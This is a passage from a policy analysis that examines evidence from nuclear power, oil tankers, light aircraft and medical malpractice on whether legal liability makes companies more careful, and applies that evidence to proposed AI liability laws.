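Courts have decided too few AI cases for anyone to measure whether liability changes what developers do, but other industries have fought liability long enough to provide evidence. Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents in 1957, raised it for oil spills in 1990 and cut it for makers of old light aircraft in 1994, and many states have limited what injured patients can recover from doctors. Each change is a rough test of the argument's second step, that companies are more careful when a rule costs them money.

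### Nuclear power

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build power reactors. The industry replied that a major accident was very unlikely but could produce claims larger than all the insurance then on sale. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission understood that insurers held back because a catastrophe was so remote that nobody could calculate its likelihood or the damage it would do.

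Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, it required reactor builders to carry a limited amount of private insurance and committed the government to cover further damage up to $500 million. At a 2002 Senate hearing, Senator James Jeffords recalled that one purpose was to remove a threat of unlimited liability that would have kept private companies out. GAO, the audit office of Congress, supported extending the Act in the 1980s partly because the industry still would not accept accident risk without financial protection.

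Nuclear companies have consistently asked to keep their Price-Anderson liability coverage. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), whose members include Westinghouse, GE Hitachi and Bechtel, told the Department of Energy that each member had a "vital interest" in keeping the coverage it receives as a department contractor.

Refusing to build is about as strong as opposition gets, but we can't infer from the nuclear industry's threat to do so whether liability would have made it more careful, because Congress capped its liability before it had to act on the threat. Nobody knows whether fully liable companies would have built safer reactors, built fewer, or built them anyway. The industry's long campaign to keep the cap doesn't show which, since even a company that was bluffing in 1957 would want to keep a valuable benefit.

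The case does weaken one inference from the AI debate. The four professors who backed SB 1047 suggested that if companies thought catastrophic risks were science fiction, they should not mind being accountable for them. Nuclear suppliers called a major accident remote but still strongly objected to liability for one. Suppose a supplier with $1 billion in assets earns $2 million on a reactor, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would cost the supplier everything. Its expected loss is only $100,000, so the sale is very profitable on average. Managers may still refuse it because they won't risk the company. Their opposition to liability would be sincere and fierce, even though M, the expected payments on well-founded claims, was small.

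The Act also protected suppliers by directing claims to the plant's operator, partly to spare small firms that sold parts and could never have paid for an accident. Ralph Nader objected in 1975 that the same provision shielded Westinghouse and General Electric, which had plenty of money. In 2024, AI investors also appealed on behalf of small firms, in their case startups. Liability protection designed for startups could likewise protect the richest developers.

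### Oil tankers

The tanker industry lost its fight, so this case is a better test. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. According to Price (1991), in *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, the Act raised the limit on a shipowner's federal liability from $150 per ton of the ship, with a ceiling of $14 million, to $1,200 per ton. For a 100,000-ton tanker, the limit rose from $14 million to $120 million. States could add their own liability, and Intertanko, an association of independent tanker owners, found that only six of 24 coastal states limited damages at all. The Act also phased in double hulls, which put a second layer between the cargo and the sea.

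Tanker owners had threatened to leave, and before the Act passed, Shell, A.P. Moller and three other companies barred their ships from every American port except an offshore terminal in Louisiana. After it took effect, Shell and other oil companies with tanker fleets refused to carry heavy crude to the United States because it is so hard to clean up, according to MarineLink's *Tanker Owners Alter Practices To Cope With Risks Under Pollution Act*. Shell also planned to cut its fleet from 90 ships to 50 and stop carrying oil for other companies.

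Turning away business costs money, so these moves are more credible than a letter to a legislator. They may still have been partly a bargaining tactic. Price cites a consultant, Frank Paine, who thought independent owners could stay away until American freight rates rose enough to cover their extra insurance. The president of Chevron Shipping expected shipowners to pass the cost on to cargo owners, who would then pass it on to consumers.

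Large spills became much rarer. The United States had 29 spills of more than a million gallons in the 17 years before the Act and one in the 11 years after it. Spills of more than 100,000 gallons fell by 85%. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found no spills above a million gallons between 1991 and 1995, the first such stretch since the Coast Guard's records began in 1973. The Council also warned that one or two accidents could have changed these results dramatically.

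Big spills had been declining before 1990, so the Act can't have caused the whole decline. Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, modelled the number of spills from tankers and barges and tried to account for other causes. They found statistically significant reductions from both the higher liability and the double hulls. The study's main weakness is that a single law introduced both, along with better preparation for spills, so their effects are hard to separate.

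The Act began forcing out single-hulled ships only in January 1995, so double hulls probably explain little of the improvement in the first few years. But Exxon's losses could explain that improvement just as well as the new liability does, because other shipowners could have learned from them without any new law. Exxon had agreed to pay more than $300 million in private settlements and roughly $2 billion to restore the coast, and a jury added $5 billion in punitive damages, which an appeals court later threw out as excessive.

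One visible sign of extra care is that Exxon Shipping told Price it was building a database of every federal and state rule and deciding who in the company was responsible for complying with each. That is mostly paperwork, though paperwork can prevent accidents. Insurers gave owners less encouragement. Premiums for a basic $500 million policy rose by 20% to 60%. The law's main precaution was the double hull, but an insurance broker, Gerard McAloon, said that fitting one would not necessarily lower premiums because underwriters weren't convinced it reduced the risk.

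WorkBoat's *Shipper support was key to OPA '90's success* reports that shippers and barge operators had embraced the Act by its 25th anniversary. Several, especially family firms, had at first feared that the cost of double hulls would put them out of business. They worried about K, the cost of compliance, at least as much as about paying for spills.

### Who carried the oil afterwards

Intertanko warned Congress in 1989 that unlimited liability would drive out responsible carriers and leave the trade to single-ship companies with few assets. Part of that prediction came true. By 1991, to avoid liability, some owners were dividing their fleets into one-ship corporations, and others were transferring ownership of the oil to foreign entities that were harder for American courts to reach.

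By contrast, Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the major oil companies carried more of their own crude in American waters after the Exxon Valdez spill than before, both in total and as a share. He explained this with a small model, whose numbers can be read as millions of dollars.

A voyage is worth $100 million unless there is a spill, in which case it is worth nothing and does $1 billion of damage. Shipping carefully costs $10 million and carries a 1% chance of a spill. Shipping carelessly costs $2 million and carries a 2% chance. An oil company that can pay for the damage expects to earn $79 million if it is careful and $76 million if it isn't, so it is careful. An independent carrier with $500 million in assets would pay only about half the damage. If the oil company hires it, the carrier ships carelessly, which doubles the chance of a spill, and the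 two together expect to earn $86 million, $7 million more than the oil company would expect to earn by shipping carefully itself.

Now suppose a court might hold the oil company vicariously liable, meaning it must pay whatever the carrier cannot. In Brooks's example, hiring the carrier is cheaper than shipping the oil itself only if the chance of this is below 70%. If damages double to $2 billion, that threshold falls to about 57%. A company facing a 65% chance would therefore hire the carrier when damages are $1 billion but ship the oil itself when they are $2 billion.

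With no vicarious liability, doubling the damages has the opposite effect, raising the advantage of hiring the carrier from $7 million to $17 million. So the same increase in liability can push a dangerous activity towards companies that can pay for accidents or away from them, depending on whether courts will hold a company responsible for those it hires. But Brooks's evidence is about who carried the oil and doesn't establish that the companies' own ships spilled less.

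In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) concluded that large firms were shedding dangerous tasks to avoid paying damages. They studied hazards that take years to cause disease, which gives a small company time to close before the claims arrive. Brooks quotes their estimate that this shedding had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20%. But counting small firms is an indirect way to detect avoidance. If liability raises prices in a hazardous industry, new firms may enter to earn those prices even if no large company is trying to shed dangerous work.

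Brooks also cites James Rebitzer's research on petrochemical plants, where large companies had outside contractors train and supervise some workers because doing it themselves could have made them liable as employers. The companies were often better at that training than the contractors, so avoiding liability probably made the plants more dangerous.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared toxic releases across American states as the states changed their pollution cleanup laws. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases, but the effect on severity appeared only when the analysis accounted for the possibility that pollution influences which states adopt strict liability. A state may pass a strict law because its pollution is bad, which would make the law look useless or harmful in a simple comparison. The study found that small firms, which the law only partly reached, may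 have specialized in riskier processes, though their number had not necessarily grown. Liability seems to have made the average company more careful while leaving a group of small ones largely unaffected.

### Light aircraft

Light aircraft offer a test in the other direction, because Congress reduced manufacturers' liability. Before that, a manufacturer could be sued over any plane it had ever built, and small planes last for decades. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt.

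The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, report that typical manufacturers faced a peak of 900 suits a year in the early 1980s and 80 in 2001. Companies had blamed liability for a fall in production, and Cessna, Beech and a reorganized Piper all began building small planes again soon after the Act passed.

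But much of that liability could not have made anyone more careful, because it was for planes already built. A design decision in 1990 could not improve a plane built in 1960, and closing the factory would not end the lawsuits over it. Manufacturers had every reason to lobby against this cost even though they could not reduce it with new designs. Liability for new planes could still influence design, since a manufacturer could make them safer and would face decades of possible claims over them. The industry complained about lawsuits over both old and new planes, so the intensity of its complaints could not show how much of the opposition was due to each.

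Helland and Tabarrok used the 18-year cutoff to study how aircraft owners and pilots respond when manufacturers become less liable. Usually, manufacturers change the product at the same time as customers change their behavior, which makes it hard to tell who caused any change in accidents. Here the planes had already been built, so only owners and pilots could adjust. The study sampled 20,000 aircraft, with accident records from 1982 to 2003, and compared planes no longer covered by manufacturer liability with those that still were.

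The chance that a plane would have an accident fell by about 11% when its owner could no longer sue the manufacturer. A second test, using only planes that turned 18 after the Act passed, gave almost the same figure, and the version published later put the drop at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old planes sooner. Pilots flew much less at night and became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. When Helland and Tabarrok analyzed the data as if the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, which suggests that aging alone didn't explain it.

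The evidence on seat belts and flight plans comes from planes that crashed, which may not be typical. In the simplest comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, accidents fell by about 15%, which was not statistically significant. The larger limitation for the argument from lobbying is that the study holds the manufacturers' conduct fixed, so although it shows that liability had made pilots less careful, it can't show whether liability had earlier made Cessna design better planes.

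Nelson and Drews estimate that the fleet grew older because fewer people bought new planes, and that this raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some people to build their own aircraft, which crash more often. If that is right, liability reduced one risky activity, the making of new planes, but made flying more dangerous as a result. The estimate depends on lawsuits having caused the fall in sales, which Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) questions. If something else caused half of the fall, liability would account for only about half of the fleet's aging.

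Pilots and owners strongly supported the 1994 Act, although they were the ones losing the right to sue. They paid for the manufacturers' liability through the price of planes, and they could do a lot to prevent accidents themselves. The strangers that the phishing agent defrauds get no discount when the developer's liability falls, and they can do little to protect themselves. The pilots' behavior is a better guide to how a business would behave if it ran an AI agent and expected the developer to pay when the agent went wrong.

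### Medicine

Each time malpractice insurance became expensive or hard to get, in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, many medical societies and insurers also warned that physicians would move away or stop practicing in the worst-affected areas unless states restricted lawsuits (Sage and Underhill 2020, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*). Many states responded by capping non-economic damages, which compensate patients for pain and suffering but not for medical bills or lost wages. If liability had been keeping doctors careful, patients should have suffered more injuries after the caps.

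*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages. An earlier version compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not adopt them in that period. Preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the five states. The increase was gradual and did not extend to deaths, so studies that counted only deaths, or only the first year or two, would have missed it.

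Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed the early version for Jotwell, called the result surprising. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue. Most doctors are insured, and careless doctors rarely pay higher premiums than careful ones. So taking more care hardly reduces M for an individual doctor. Engstrom also noted that the injury data came from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and that some other change in the five states' health systems could have caused the increase.

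Zabinski and Black's conclusion is unusual. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which detected no link between doctors' liability and the quality of care.

| Outcome studied | Studies | No link with liability | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Childbirth outcomes | 16 | 9 | 7 |
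| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety incidents | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine their numbers, so the counts give a small, imprecise study as much weight as a large one.

Sage and Underhill accepted the review's overall answer but saw a problem with cause and effect. Of the 37 studies, 21 measured liability partly by the number or cost of claims or the price of insurance. But bad care leads to claims, so a hospital with careless surgeons will have more injuries and more lawsuits, and that can hide any deterrent effect the lawsuits have. Studies of changes in the law avoid most of this problem, but many doctors don't know their state's law, let alone that it has changed, and a cap can't make doctors less careful if they don't know about it.

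In the newest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) covered more studies and reached a similar conclusion. From more than 100 findings, they concluded that caps reduce claims and some kinds of treatment without generally harming patients. They list Zabinski and Black among the exceptions, along with a study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the research, and hospitals benefit from caps, but the association did not control the conclusions. Courtemanche and Garuccio also acknowledge that a finding of no effect can mean either that the law changed nothing or that the study was too imprecise to detect a change.

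The amount of damages may matter less than the standard of care doctors must meet. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, by Frakes and Jena, examined states that changed the standard courts use to judge doctors. Care appeared to improve when the standard was raised but did not appear to get worse when it was lowered. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that the gains came in areas where care had been poor. A negligence rule for AI could work the same way, by raising the weakest developers towards standards that others already follow.

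These numbers are easily overstated when they are repeated, as one California estimate shows. UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *California malpractice cap on noneconomic losses associated with 16% more adverse events* (2022) describes an analysis by Jack Needleman, who cited research in which caps raised adverse events by 16%. He calculated that removing California's cap could cut $1.5 billion of spending on preventable harm by 16%, or up to $245 million. But reversing a 16% increase lowers the higher total by only about 14%, which would save about $207 million. The estimate also assumes that care would improve as fast as it had declined.

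The evidence suggests that malpractice liability has a small effect on safety and is more likely to affect minor injuries than deaths. Doctors' threats to leave had some basis, since several studies find that caps on damages brought more doctors to a state, though others find no change or a gain only in rural areas. Doctors also performed fewer heart procedures after caps, apparently with no increase in deaths from heart disease, so some of the care that liability had encouraged probably did little for patients.

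The evidence from car accidents is equally unclear. Where no-fault insurance replaced lawsuits between drivers, careless driving cost drivers less. Engstrom writes that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, while more sophisticated studies of American states found none.

### Whether opposition predicted the response

Companies and professionals responded to liability in three ways. They took more care, did less of the risky activity, or tried to avoid paying.

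| | More care | Less activity | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | No test, because Congress capped liability first | Companies threatened not to build | Lobbying to obtain and keep the cap |
| Oil tankers | Probably, with far fewer large spills | Some boycotts, and less heavy crude | One-ship companies, foreign cargo owners |
| Light aircraft | Unknown for manufacturers | Manufacturers stopped production, then resumed | Lobbying for the 1994 Act |
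| Medicine | Small effect at most | Fewer doctors in some states | Lobbying for damages caps |

All four groups fought liability hard, but the results were very different, so the strength of the opposition did not predict how each group would respond. Tanker owners and doctors both warned that responsible people would leave the business. Oil spills fell sharply after tanker owners' liability rose, while hospital deaths barely changed when doctors' liability fell.

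Opponents' statements about their own plans were a somewhat better guide. Shell said it would stay away from American ports, and for a time it largely did. Aircraft manufacturers blamed lawsuits for their decline and came back when Congress limited those lawsuits. In both cases the companies gave up sales, which is expensive to do just to support an argument. Predictions about what others would do were less reliable. Industry observers expected major oil companies to hand their cargoes to companies with few assets to lose, but the major companies did the opposite.

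The details of a liability law predicted changes in conduct better than the campaigns against it did. Oil companies kept their cargoes when courts might hold them responsible for a carrier's spill. Doctors had little financial reason to be careful when their premiums didn't depend on their records. Pilots became safer when they could no longer recover damages from someone else. A reader forecasting how an AI developer would respond to a bill would learn more from checking whether it covers subsidiaries and contractors, and whether safer developers would pay less, than from counting the letters against it.

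Further lobbying was the most common response. Aircraft manufacturers and doctors already faced liability and persuaded lawmakers to reduce it. The tanker industry could not get the Oil Pollution Act repealed, but the argument continued over the regulations. A year after the Act passed, the White House budget office sent back the Coast Guard's draft rules requiring owners to prove they could pay for a spill, and asked for an analysis of costs and benefits. Tanker insurers said their usual certificates probably would not count as proof. Requiring proof that owners can pay is the main defense against one-ship companies, and AI bills that require insurance would face the same problem if insurers refused to take part.

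### Which fights left a record

These four cases are not a fair sample of liability rules, because researchers study laws that caused loud arguments and produced good data. If a company quietly improved its product in response to a new rule, there may be no hearing, boycott or study.

Companies also often defeat liability rules, and they have the most reason to fight those that would change their conduct. Suppose legislators propose 100 rules, half of which would change conduct, and companies defeat 80% of that half but only 20% of the rest. Then 10 rules that change conduct would pass, along with 40 that don't. A researcher who studied only the laws that passed would conclude that liability changes conduct 20% of the time, although half of the proposed rules would have done so. Such a study would leave out cases like the nuclear one.

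Laws passed after disasters bias the sample in the opposite direction, because they look more effective than they are. Accidents tend to become less severe after an unusually bad year whatever the law does, and a frightened industry is already being more careful. Congress, for example, raised tanker owners' liability just after one of the worst spills in American history. The AI proposals that followed the July 2026 breaches could also get undeserved credit if the next year happens to be quieter.

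### How AI developers differ

Like Exxon, which could pay billions of dollars and stay in business, the leading AI developers have more to lose than a one-ship company or a family barge operator. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover an accident many times as costly as the Exxon Valdez, if its suppliers didn't get the money first. The tanker evidence is encouraging for accidents of that size, because a rich defendant has a reason to prevent them. Smaller companies that run agents built on other firms' models may be more like the independent carriers in Brooks's example, and a developer could leave the riskiest work to them.

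The possible harm from AI has no limit like those in oil shipping and light aviation. A tanker can't spill more oil than it carries, and a light aircraft seats fewer than 20 people. The catastrophes that AI bills cover start at around 100 deaths or $500 million of damage and could go far beyond what any company can pay. Nuclear power is the closest match among the four industries, but Congress capped its liability, so its record can't show whether full liability would have changed its conduct.

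Data on past accidents may matter even more. The American light aircraft in Helland and Tabarrok's data had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone, and the Coast Guard had recorded spills for 17 years before the Oil Pollution Act. Courts, insurers and companies could learn from those records which precautions worked. Everyday AI harms, such as fraud by AI agents, may soon produce similar data. But there is almost no data on AI catastrophes, so a developer can't easily tell how much a safety measure reduces its liability. The officials who struggled to insure reactors in the 1950s had the same difficulty.

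A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change or withdraw it at any time, so liability can still make the company more careful years after release. Developers have much less control over a model they have published, as Cessna does over a plane it has sold, so most of the deterrence would have to come before release. The Future of Life Institute's model legislation would end strict liability for published models after five years, much as the 1994 Act did for planes after 18.
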